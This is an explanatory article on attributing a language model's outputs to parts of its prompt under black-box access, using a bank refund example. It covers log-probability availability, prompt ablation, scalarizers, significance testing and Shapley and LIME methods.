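# Explaining a language model's behaviour without access to its internal representations

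## What can be seen of a language model from outside, and what would explain its answer?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A sampling procedure picks one piece and adds it to the passage, and the process repeats. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models through an interface that accepts a prompt and returns an answer, while the network stays on the company's machines. A bank or a researcher who wants to know why such a model gave a particular answer usually has only prompts and answers to study.

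A user with black-box access to a language model can send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with output probabilities, and nothing more. A user with internal access can read the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, set by training) and its attention and hidden states while it runs. Long before chatbots existed, researchers explained simpler machine-learning systems from outside by changing the inputs and watching the result. This is harder with language models because their output is open-ended text and the same prompt can produce different answers.

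### From prompt to answer

A tokeniser first cuts a language model's input into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", an example from the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, becomes eight tokens: "Is", " this", " the", " Kr", "usty", " Kr", "ab" and "?". Google's *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, the Japanese edition of its guide to generation parameters, estimates that a token averages about four characters, so that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 words. Users know what they typed, and can reproduce the split if the developer publishes the tokeniser. They may not know the whole input, though, because chat products commonly put the developer's own instructions ahead of the question.

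Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that the network's layers revise one after another. The vector that a layer computes for a token is that token's hidden state. By the later layers the hidden state at the final "?" carries information about the whole question, and attention is the mechanism that moved it there. For every token, an attention layer computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. The weight with which token i draws on token j, where j is either an earlier token or i itself, is

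a(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over all tokens up to i. The weights for one token add up to 1. The layer mixes the value vectors in those proportions and adds the result, after a further matrix multiplication, to the hidden state. Each layer runs many such calculations side by side, so a single prompt produces hundreds or thousands of attention patterns. A second component in each layer, a small feed-forward network, transforms each token's hidden state separately. An outside user sees none of this.

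After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, about 200,000 of them in GPT-5. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens the distribution when below 1 and flattens it when above 1. In the Krusty Krab example, the most likely first token is "No", with a log-probability of −1.018, which is a probability of about 36% (e^−1.018 ≈ 0.36). Developers report logarithms partly because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. Some interfaces return a few of these log-probabilities, and many return none.

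Sampling comes next. Under a common rule called top-p, the procedure keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen limit, and discards the rest. In Google's example, tokens A, B and C have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the limit is 0.5, so only A and B are kept. At temperature 1, their chances become 60% and 40%. If the procedure then applies a temperature of 0.5 to those two, A's chance rises to about 69%. At temperature 0, the procedure always picks the most likely token, although Google warns that answers can still vary slightly and that fixing the random seed does not guarantee identical ones.

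At temperature 1 and with no sampling cut-off, a model that gives "No" a 36% probability as the first word of its answer will begin some other way in roughly two runs out of three. Part of the reason it wrote "No" in a particular run is therefore chance. The rest is whatever made the probability 36% rather than 5% or 90%, which is what most explanation methods try to account for. Because of this randomness, one changed answer after one changed prompt is weak evidence that the edit had an effect. The user has to run both prompts repeatedly to separate the effect of the edit from chance.

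The sampled token joins the passage and the whole calculation runs again. In many current models, a long stretch of this generated text never reaches the user. OpenAI describes its reasoning models as producing internal reasoning tokens before the response. Writing r for one such stretch of hidden text, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_r P(r | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, r).

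A log-probability for the visible answer would measure only how likely that answer was given the hidden reasoning the model produced on that run. An answer can be nearly certain given that reasoning and still change on the next run, because the model may reason differently.

### Levels of access

Users of language models have one of four broad kinds of access.

| Access | What the user can read | What the user can change |
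|---|---|---|
| Text only | Answers, sometimes with a summary of the reasoning | The prompt and some settings |
| Text with some log-probabilities | Answers, plus scores for the chosen tokens and a few alternatives | The prompt and some settings |
| Fine-tuning interface | Answers from the model before and after further training | The prompt, some settings and the training examples |
| Open weights | Answers, all output probabilities, attention, hidden states and weights | Anything, including the hidden states during a run |

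These kinds of access do not follow a strict order from least to most. A fine-tuning interface lets the user control what a model learns, but the training happens on the developer's machines and the user gets back only a new model name to send prompts to. The interface may or may not return log-probabilities. Only open weights give people outside the company that built the model access to its internals, and the developer may still keep the training data private.

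A user can partly close the gap between the first two rows of the table by paying for more calls. With text only, the user can estimate the probability of "No" by sending the same question many times and counting. With 100 repeats and a true probability of 36%, the standard error of the estimate is √(0.36 × 0.64 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many calls. A log-probability gives the figure in one call. Counting works worst for rare outputs. A token with a probability of one in a thousand will be absent from about nine out of ten batches of 100. If the developer applies a top-p limit, some tokens will never appear however often the user asks. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* notes a cruder alternative, recording only whether the most likely token changes, which works on any interface but misses shifts too small to change that token.

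### What the leading interfaces return in late 2026

For a time, access to log-probabilities was widening. In *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, Dong (2025) announced for Google that its Gemini models on the Vertex AI platform would return these scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. The scores show which other tokens the model might have written and how close they came, but not what in the prompt or the network made them close, so Dong's claim that "the model's reasoning is no longer a black box" was too strong. The scores were still useful, partly because, as Google's *Content generation parameters* points out, the token the model outputs may differ from the top candidate, and a user who reads only the text cannot tell when that has happened.

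Google has since withdrawn log-probabilities from its newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, while the older 2.5 Flash still did. Someone replied that this was working as intended but gave no reason. The reply is weak evidence of Google's policy, but it agrees with an error message that another user posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, which states that the Gemini 3.1 Pro preview does not support the feature.

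According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom values for temperature and top-p. In the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, one developer reported getting log-probabilities from those two earlier models by setting the reasoning effort to "none", though not when also requesting output in a fixed format. Astra has no "none" setting, so this workaround is unavailable. The changelog entries for the cheaper GPT-6 Sol, Luna and Terra do not mention log-probabilities. OpenAI has also begun to recommend a newer model, gpt-6.2-astra, for most reasoning work.

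Researchers who lose the sampling controls can also no longer set the temperature to 0, so random variation affects every comparison. If they cannot see the top-p limit, they do not know which outputs the developer has ruled out. A poster in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* claimed that OpenAI had earlier fixed top-p at 0.98 for GPT-5 models. If so, repeated sampling would have recovered the model's distribution without its least likely tokens.

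*Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* reports that Anthropic's Claude models return no log-probabilities. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought, the text it generates while working towards an answer. The interface can return a summary written by a different model, but for recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, it does so only if the user requests one. Anthropic says that it withholds the raw text to prevent misuse, and that the summaries keep the key ideas. Outsiders cannot check the second claim because they never see the raw text.

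Google likewise returns summaries of the "raw thoughts" of its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and withholds the thoughts themselves. Its interface also reports how many tokens the hidden reasoning took, so a user can tell when one prompt led to far more reasoning than another.

Prompting the model for the missing text may not help either. Anthropic warns that several recent Claude models might refuse a request to include their internal reasoning in the answer, and the interface labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". An ordinary request for reasons is not the same as a request for internal reasoning, but a researcher who collects self-explanations from these models has to word the question carefully and count the refusals.

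Open-weight models are the exception. Anyone who runs OpenAI's gpt-oss models can read their raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the company's hosted models do not offer this. So the models that outsiders can examine most closely are usually not the ones that most people use.

### What fine-tuning does

A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of text. For each token the training procedure computes the loss, −log p(correct next token), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand customer letters with the replies that a bank would like to send. In the supervised form the loss for a prompt x and a desired answer y is

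L = −Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

so the model learns to make the desired answer more probable, token by token. Other forms use other signals. Preference tuning supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one, and reinforcement fine-tuning scores answers that the model itself has generated. The model as it was before the fine-tuning under study is the base model.

This procedure can change the model's behaviour on subjects outside the training examples, because many of the weights that handle customer letters also handle recipes and computer code. The bank therefore cannot tell from the training data alone what its new model has learned.

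Updating every weight is expensive, and many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds on:

W′ = W + (α / r) B A.

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% of that. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Training so few weights can still change the model's behaviour substantially, because the added product can affect the hidden state of every token that passes through the layer.

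A researcher with internal access can remove a LoRA update, scale it down or inspect it separately, because the product B A is the entire change to the weight matrix it modifies. A user who only sends prompts cannot tell whether the developer used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning interfaces are also becoming scarcer. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down eight days later, along with their fine-tuned versions. People outside the company will then find it hard to repeat research that compared those models before and after fine-tuning.

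A provider can also change the model behind a name without the user doing anything. OpenAI regularly replaces the model behind its "chat-latest" name, for instance on 7 October 2026. A researcher who sends the same prompts to that name in September and in November may be comparing two different models.

### Three requests for an explanation

Suppose the bank uses a language model to sort letters into complaints and enquiries. A customer whose letter was misfiled wants to know why the model produced that particular output. The bank's auditor cares more about the model's general behaviour, such as whether it treats every letter containing the word "refund" as a complaint. After fine-tuning on the bank's archive, the model flags twice as many letters as before, and the engineer responsible wants to know what changed.

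The three need different evidence. Removing a sentence from the customer's letter and running the model again (prompt ablation) helps explain that single decision. It does not answer the auditor's question, because the word "refund" may change the decision on one letter and make no difference to a thousand others. General claims need to be tested on many letters, chosen to cover the cases that matter. The engineer has to run both versions of the model on the same letters, because a full account of the new model could include habits that the base model already had.

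Whichever question it answers, an explanation can be wrong without its reader noticing. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds. Suppose the sorting model files every letter with one troublesome branch's letterhead as a complaint. If an angry letter arrives from that branch, "The customer sounds angry" is a plausible explanation of the model's decision but an unfaithful one. A complete printout of the model's calculations would be faithful but wouldn't help anyone understand the decision.

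Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers can ask people to rate explanations, or compare the explanations with the words that people marked as important. A high score shows that an explanation matches human expectations, so plausibility is a poor test if the worry is that the model works in some unexpected way. Testing faithfulness requires experiments. If anger drove the decision, a politely worded letter from the same branch should get a different decision. If it does not, the explanation has failed, and the bank has learned this from prompts and outputs alone. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because several different internal processes could give the same results on the letters tried.

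Anthropic and Google return summaries of their models' reasoning. A summary may misstate the hidden reasoning text, which may itself misstate what produced the answer.

### Two meanings of "probing"

Researchers use "probing" for two procedures that need quite different access. Behavioural probing, which requires only black-box access, means testing what a model knows or prefers by asking it chosen questions. The bank might give the model 500 invented letters that vary in tone, length and branch, and tabulate the results.

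A probing classifier is a small model trained to read a property off hidden states. To build one, a researcher runs labelled letters through the language model, saves the hidden state h of (say) the final token at one layer, and fits a formula such as

P(angry | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where training sets the vector w and the number b. If the classifier picks out angry letters that it has not met before, the hidden states contain information about anger. Whether the language model *uses* that information when it sorts letters is a separate question. To answer it researchers intervene, for instance by activation patching: they copy hidden states from one run or model into another and check whether the behaviour follows. The classifier and the patching both require internal access.

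Methods that compare a model before and after fine-tuning by tracking shifts in attention or hidden states need access to the internals of both versions. Outsiders therefore cannot apply them directly to a closed model, even one they fine-tuned themselves through the developer's interface. Having the weights of the fine-tuned version is not enough if the base model is unavailable, because these methods need both for the comparison.

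A researcher who cannot see a closed model's hidden states has two substitutes, each suited to a slightly different question. The researcher can fine-tune an open-weight model on the same data and study that, but the findings then describe the open model, and their relevance to the closed one is a guess that can only partly be checked from behaviour. The researcher can also feed the closed model's answers to a separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors, and measure how far the answers have moved in meaning. This shows a change in what the closed model writes, but the hidden states that produced the writing remain inaccessible.

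## What does removing part of a prompt show?

Suppose the bank also uses its language model to decide requests for fee refunds. Each prompt contains the bank's refund rules, some facts about the account and the customer's letter. The model replies with a short paragraph that approves or denies the request. A customer whose request was denied wants to know which sentence in the prompt led to the denial. Without access to the model's internals, the most direct way to find out is to remove a sentence, run the model again and see what changes.

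Researchers call the simplest version of this prompt ablation leave-one-out:

1. Split the prompt x into parts, such as sentences.
2. Run the model on the whole prompt and turn the output into a number, s(x).
3. Remove part i, leave everything else as it was, and run the model again.
4. Score the new output by the same rule to get s(x without i).
5. Put part i back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next part.

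The effect of part i is the difference between the two scores:

effect(i) = s(x) − s(x without i).

If s measures how often the model denies the request, a positive effect means part i made denial more likely, and a negative effect means it made denial less likely. An effect near zero means the model would have behaved much the same without part i. The model may still have used part i, because another part of the prompt may contain the same information. Anyone with the model's weights can approximate these effects from gradients, without running the model separately for each part.

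Leap Laboratories' *Why did ChatGPT say that?* introduces PIZZA, a free tool for this kind of analysis, with an example from GPT-3.5, now an old model. The prompt described Mary putting an apple in a box labelled "pencils", asked what John, who had just come into the room, thinks is in the box, and ended with "Answer in 1 word". GPT-3.5 got it wrong. PIZZA scored the effect of each word in that last instruction between 0.14 and 0.31, and each fragment of "pencils" at only 0.09. When the researchers changed the instruction, the answer improved. They also concluded that the instruction mattered more than the contents of the box, but this contradicts their own scores, in which "apple" had the highest of any word, 0.36. The successful rewording is better evidence than the scores, although one example from a model that samples its answers does not prove much.

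Users can remove only the text that they control, so the effect of any hidden instructions from the developer remains unmeasured.

### Turning an answer into a number

To subtract one output from another, we must first convert the text that a language model returns into numbers. The scalarizer is the rule for this conversion, and the choice of scalarizer determines what the effects mean.

If the interface returns log-probabilities, the user can keep the model's original answer fixed and measure how likely that same answer is after each removal. *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on cheaper approximations to leave-one-out, uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, average over the answer's ℓ tokens instead, so that long and short answers are comparable:

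s(x) = (1/ℓ) Σ_t log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), x).

An interface that reports only the few most likely tokens may not be enough for this, because removing a crucial sentence can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off the list. Some interfaces avoid the problem by scoring text that the user supplies. For IBM's Granite 3.3 model, Monteiro Paes and colleagues submitted the original answer as part of the input, requested no new text, and read the log-probabilities of the input tokens.

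A user who sees only the model's text can compare the answer to each shortened prompt with the original answer, for instance by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. BERTScore is a finer-grained alternative that matches the two answers token by token before computing a similarity score.

An example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows how much the result depends on the choice of scalarizer. A model reads a short biography of Beyoncé and answers a question about her birthplace with "She was born and raised in Houston". Removing the words "and raised" from the biography changes the answer to "She was born in Houston" and lowers the similarity score from 1.0 to 0.4. If the whole sentence about Houston is removed, the model answers that the information is not in the context, and the score is 0.01. By this measure "and raised" matters a great deal, even though removing it left the birthplace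 in the answer unchanged. A user who cares only about the birthplace can instead use a scalarizer that checks whether the answer contains "Houston", in which case removing "and raised" has no effect.

Checking for a chosen word or decision is often best when the question is narrow. For the refund model, s(x) can be the share of sampled replies that deny the request. This measure needs no second model and gives a result the customer can understand, but it ignores everything else about the reply, including any change in the bank's reasons.

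### How much does the choice of scalarizer matter?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues built MExGen, which scores parts of a document by their effect on a summary or an answer. They compared six scalarizers, which turn the effect on the output into a number. One uses log-probabilities and the other five need only text. For DistilBART, a small summarising model, they ranked the parts of each news article under every scalarizer and measured how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. BERTScore and the embedding similarity agreed at 0.91. Log-probability agreed much less with the text-only scalarizers, with values between 0.43 and 0.58.

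The researchers compared how faithful the rankings were by deleting the highest-ranked parts first, until a fifth of the text was gone, and measuring how far the output moved from the original. A faithful ranking should make the output change sharply early on. Log-probability rankings did well even when a different scalarizer measured the change, so the researchers recommend log-probabilities wherever they are available. Among the text-only scalarizers, BERTScore came closest to log-probabilities.

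Removing one part at a time also compared well with methods that remove several parts together. With DistilBART on one set of news articles, it scored 13.1 on this test, slightly below MExGen's two more elaborate methods (13.6 and 13.8) and well above an existing tool, PartitionSHAP (9.4). The test evaluates removal-based scores by removing more text, so it can show whether the scores predict the results of further deletions, but not whether deletion is the right way to measure importance.

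In MExGen's user study comparing scalarizers, 57% of 88 machine-learning practitioners thought that the explanations based on BERTScore better captured how the model had produced its summary, while 35% chose those based on log-probabilities. The participants could not see what the model had relied on, so their answers measure how plausible the explanations seemed. The study therefore does not support the inference by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that text-only access may sometimes involve no loss, and the low agreement between the rankings suggests that something is lost.

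### Separating an effect from chance

The MExGen experiments used greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0, so one run per prompt was enough. Users of models that don't offer this setting, such as GPT-6 Astra, have to sample several outputs per prompt.

Suppose the bank runs its refund prompt 100 times and the model denies the request in 80 of the replies. Part A of the prompt is the sentence "The customer paid the fee eight months ago", and part B is "The customer opened the account in 2019". The bank removes each part in turn and takes another 100 samples each time. The model denies the request in 35% of replies when A is removed and in 78% when B is removed.

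Each share p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the standard error of a difference combines two of these:

SE = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

For part A, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.35 × 0.65/100), or 6.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way.

| Prompt | Share of "deny" | Standard error | Effect of the missing part | Standard error of the effect | 95% interval |
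|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80% | 4.0 points | – | – | – |
| Without A | 35% | 4.8 points | 45 points | 6.2 points | 33 to 57 |
| Without B | 78% | 4.1 points | 2 points | 5.8 points | −9 to 13 |

Part A's effect is more than seven times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Part B's effect could easily be due to chance. B may still have a real effect, since the samples are compatible with anything from a 9-point decrease in the denial rate to a 13-point increase. The bank would need roughly 3,300 samples of each prompt to distinguish a true effect of 2 points from chance.

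Counting works because the bank knows which word to look for. Open-ended text, such as legal advice, has no single word to count. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes a test for such text, called Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA). DBSA replaces each word with near-synonyms, whereas ordinary ablation deletes text. The researchers used GPT-4 to supply the synonyms.

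For each swap, DBSA collects a set of replies to the original prompt and a set of replies to the altered one, 40 of each by default in the published code. The method embeds every reply as a vector and computes the energy distance between the two sets:

E = 2 × (mean distance between replies from different sets) − (mean distance within the first set) − (mean distance within the second set).

If the swap made no difference, replies from different sets will be about as far apart as replies from the same set, and E will be close to zero. To find out how large E can get by chance, the code shuffles all 80 replies together, splits them into two new groups of 40 and recomputes E, repeating this 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which E is at least as large as the original E. The test reuses replies the user already has, so it needs no further calls to the model.

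In one demonstration, a model analysed a contract for developing AI software. The words that most affected its replies included "agreement", "California" and "AI software", while "product" and "governed" had little effect. Rauba and colleagues go too far when they say that this validates the model's behaviour and gives legal teams confidence in its output, because a model can respond strongly to the word "California" and still get Californian law wrong.

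The other demonstration used the notes on a 45-year-old man with worsening shortness of breath. None of the five words with the largest effects reached the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the researchers took this to confirm that the model was stable. But with only 40 replies per prompt, the test could easily miss a modest effect, just as the bank's 100 samples were too few to settle the matter for part B. DBSA also makes effects easier to miss by reporting the mean p-value over all of a word's synonyms. If three synonyms have p-values of 0.01, 0.6 and 0.8, the reported figure is 0.47, which hides the one swap that may have mattered.

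Noise may also be part of the reason that, when Rauba and colleagues ranked words by their effect on seven models, the rankings barely agreed. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was 0.14, and the highest between any two models was 0.44. If most words in a prompt have effects too small to distinguish from zero, their order is largely random and will differ between models. Rauba and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences between the models, which is also possible.

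DBSA is a word-by-word version of a more general test, by the same three researchers, for any change to a prompt or a model. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) sets out the general test and is more careful about negative results. It states that a high p-value means only that the test detected no shift in meaning under the chosen similarity measure, and that the model's output may still have changed in other ways. This matters for the bank because an embedding model may place "we can refund the fee" and "we cannot refund the fee" close together.

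The same paper also gives a way to test many changes at once while controlling the error rate. Without such a correction, a user who tests 12 sentences at the 5% level should expect 0.6 false alarms if none of them matters. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives about 0.4%, and Part A would still pass easily.

### What the calls add up to

Testing each sentence of a 12-sentence prompt requires 13 versions, the complete prompt and 12 with one sentence missing. At 50 samples each, explaining a single decision takes 650 calls. If the interface can score a given answer and the model does no hidden reasoning, log-probabilities reduce this to 13 calls. Even this method takes a lot of computation for long documents, because the model has to process nearly the whole text every time. *AttriBoT* notes that leave-one-out on a large context can take orders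 of magnitude more computation than producing the answer.

Even with 650 calls, the estimates are imprecise. With 50 samples of each prompt and a denial rate near 80%, the standard error of an effect is 8 points, so the bank cannot reliably detect effects smaller than about 16 points. The most efficient improvement is to take more samples of the complete prompt, since all 12 comparisons use it. Another 50 would reduce the standard error to about 7 points, while spreading the extra samples evenly over all 13 prompts would take more than 200 calls to do the same. Sampling error in the complete prompt's denial rate also matters more than error in any other prompt's, because it shifts all 12 estimated effects in the same direction.

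DBSA needs more calls because it replaces one word at a time and tries several synonyms for each. A 60-word prompt with three synonyms per word and 40 replies per version needs 7,240 calls.

MExGen makes fewer calls to the model by scoring large parts of the prompt first and splitting only those with high scores. It starts with whole sentences and rescales their scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1. It then picks up to k of the highest-scoring sentences that exceed a set threshold, splits them into phrases of at most about ten words, and scores the phrases. For the larger models in their experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split the top quarter of the sentences and set no threshold.

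If each of the bank's 12 sentences contains four phrases, scoring every phrase separately takes 49 versions of the prompt. Scoring the sentences first and then only the phrases in the top three takes 13 + 12 = 25 versions. At 50 samples per version, this saves 1,200 calls. PIZZA offers a similar search that starts with large overlapping chunks. Leap Laboratories say it works best on long prompts where only a few words matter. If almost every word matters, the search can take over four times as many calls as there are tokens.

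These searches can miss influential phrases. A sentence may contain one phrase that favours denial and another that favours approval, so its overall effect is near zero and the search never tests the phrases separately. MExGen also refines only the highest-scoring parts, so it does not break down a sentence that counted strongly against the answer. A customer who wants to know what counted in her favour would need a search that ranks effects by size, regardless of sign.

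### Does the hole itself change the answer?

Deleting text can leave a prompt that nobody would write. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of removing "is" from "This movie is great", which leaves "This movie great". If the model then behaves differently, the cause might be the missing information or the broken sentence. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, argued that erasing words produces sentences unlike the text the model was trained on, and that the resulting scores are misleading.

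Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, do not accept the objection in this simple form. They point out that, for a particular trained model, the change to the input unambiguously caused the change in output. A model whose training data included damaged sentences might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

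Hase and colleagues think the real problem is that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, and it may not. When the input resembles nothing in that data, the model's response may depend on accidents such as the random starting values of its weights. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns to label single words as positive or negative. To explain one of its decisions, a researcher replaces the word with a special mask token. Every explanation now depends on how the classifier responds to the mask token alone, which it learned nothing about. The measured effects are real, but they partly reflect an arbitrary response to that token.

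Their remedy is to also train the model on inputs with most of the words missing, so that it learns to handle them. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points and made the models much more robust to missing text. An outsider cannot retrain a closed model in this way. Some of the other techniques Hase and colleagues compared, such as blanking out a token's vector or changing which tokens the attention layers can use, also require internal access. A user with only black-box access has to choose between ways of editing the text.

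| Edit | What happens to "The customer paid the fee eight months ago" | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence disappears | Later text may refer to something that is no longer there |
| Masking | "[sentence removed]" takes its place | The model may react to the placeholder, for example by asking for the missing facts |
| Replacement | "The customer paid the fee by card" takes its place | The effect depends on which replacement the user picked |

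To make replacement less arbitrary, the user can average over many substitutes. Kim and colleagues propose marginalising the missing word, which means weighting every candidate w by how likely it is given the rest of the text:

p(answer | x without i) = Σ_w p(w | rest of x) × p(answer | x with w in place of i).

A user without access to those probabilities can have another model write the substitutes. This doesn't have to increase the number of calls, because each of the 50 samples for a part can use a different substitute.

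Replacement requires deciding where the substitutes come from. If the customer's letter also contains the words "I know this was a long time ago", substitutes that fit the rest of the prompt will nearly all mention old payments, so the model will keep denying the request and the original sentence will seem not to matter. Substitutes drawn without regard to the rest of the prompt avoid this problem, but some of them will contradict the letter. *Finding Structure in Language Models* reports an argument from the theory of causation that only the second approach is correct, because an intervention on one part should break its connection with the others. However, this approach brings back the unnatural prompts that replacement was meant to avoid.

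DBSA replaces words with near-synonyms. This keeps the sentence grammatical, so the damage is usually small, but it tests the model's sensitivity to wording more than its use of the information. The swaps also don't always preserve the meaning. In a prompt about insider trading, the substitutes for "insider" included "in-house" and "internal", but neither "in-house trading" nor "internal trading" describes the same crime.

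It is unclear how much this matters for current models. Hase and colleagues experimented on text classifiers, which learn from much narrower data than modern chat models do. Chat models are trained on plenty of typing errors, fragments and incomplete letters, and removing a whole sentence usually leaves normal text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues had a language model fill the gaps left by missing words and found no measurable benefit over leaving them empty. They mention this side experiment only briefly, among ideas for future work, but it suggests that careful replacement is not always worth the effort.

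The bank can check whether the gap left by a deletion affects its results. Removing part B also left a gap, but the denial rate moved by only 2 points, so a missing sentence alone does not seem to affect this model's decisions much. The bank could then replace part A with the sentence about paying by card and take another 100 samples. A denial rate near 35% would support the view that the age of the payment drove the decisions. If the rate went back to around 80%, the model may have been reacting to the gap instead.

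## How are the joint effects of several prompt parts measured?

Leave-one-out gives misleading scores when a prompt states the same reason twice. Suppose that in a second refund request the account record shows that the customer paid the fee eight months ago (sentence A), and the customer's letter mentions the same date (sentence B). The bank's model denies the request with probability 0.9 if the prompt contains either sentence or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Removing only A changes the probability of denial by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and so does removing only B. A reader of these scores might conclude that the age of the payment had no effect on the decision, but it raised the probability of denial from 0.1 to 0.9.

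To detect this, the bank has to remove both sentences at once. That is easy with two sentences, but a prompt of 12 sentences has 4,096 possible subsets, and one of 30 has over a billion. The methods below differ in which subsets they try and how they turn the results into scores.

### Shapley values

A part's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which the parts could be added. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 as a way for a group of players to share their joint winnings. A and B can go into the prompt in two orders:

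| Order | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The two values add up to 0.8, the whole difference that the sentences make together. In general, if v(S) is the score when the prompt contains only the parts in S, the Shapley value of part i among n parts is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

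where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Since the number of subsets doubles with each extra part, users usually estimate the average from a sample. They put the parts in a random order, start with none of them in the prompt, add them one at a time and record how the score changes at each step. They repeat this with new orders and average the changes for each part.

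This works with text alone. Each version of the prompt needs only one reply because the noise averages out over the orders, and the reply is scored 1 for a denial and 0 for anything else. For a 12-sentence prompt, 100 orders take 1,300 calls. If the other ten sentences have no effect, the standard error of A's value is about 6 percentage points. Leave-one-out took 650 calls for a standard error of 8 points, so the Shapley estimate doesn't need far more calls for similar precision. But it relies heavily on prompts with many sentences missing, and the model may react to the gaps.

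Shapley values may also not show how the parts combine. A second model might deny the request with probability 0.9 if A and B are both present, and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever sentence is added second now contributes 0.8, so each again has a Shapley value of 0.4. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 0.8 for this model and 0 for the first model. A user who computes both scores can therefore tell the two models apart, at least when only two sentences matter.

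### Fitting a simple formula to the model's answers

Another approach is to try random subsets and fit a surrogate model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which dates from 2016, made this popular for classifiers:

1. Make many versions of the prompt, each with a random selection of parts removed. Write z_i = 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing.
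2. Run the model on each version and turn the output into a number s with a scalarizer.
3. Give each version a weight w = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original prompt and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Choose the numbers b₀, b₁, …, b_n that minimise Σ w (s − b₀ − Σ_i b_i z_i)².

The coefficient b_i is the attribution for part i. Fitting the regression to the four versions of the first refund prompt, with equal weights, gives A and B attributions of 0.4 each. The formula predicts denial probabilities of 0.3 with neither sentence, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both, but the true values are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. A weighted sum cannot represent the fact that adding either sentence has no effect when the other is already present.

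The coefficients depend a good deal on the weights. If each missing sentence divides a version's weight by ten, the version missing both A and B hardly counts, and the two coefficients fall to about 0.07. If the weights fall steeply enough, LIME reproduces the misleading zeros of leave-one-out.

LIME originally explained models that return a class and its probability. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) extends it to generated text by measuring how much the output changes with Word Mover's Distance, the least total distance that the words of one text must travel in an embedding space to become the words of the other. It uses the same distance between prompts to set the weights, then fits a weighted sum and displays the coefficients as a heatmap over the prompt. The method needs only text, but the distance doesn't measure the direction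 in which an answer changed, so a word that favours approval and one that favours denial can get the same score.

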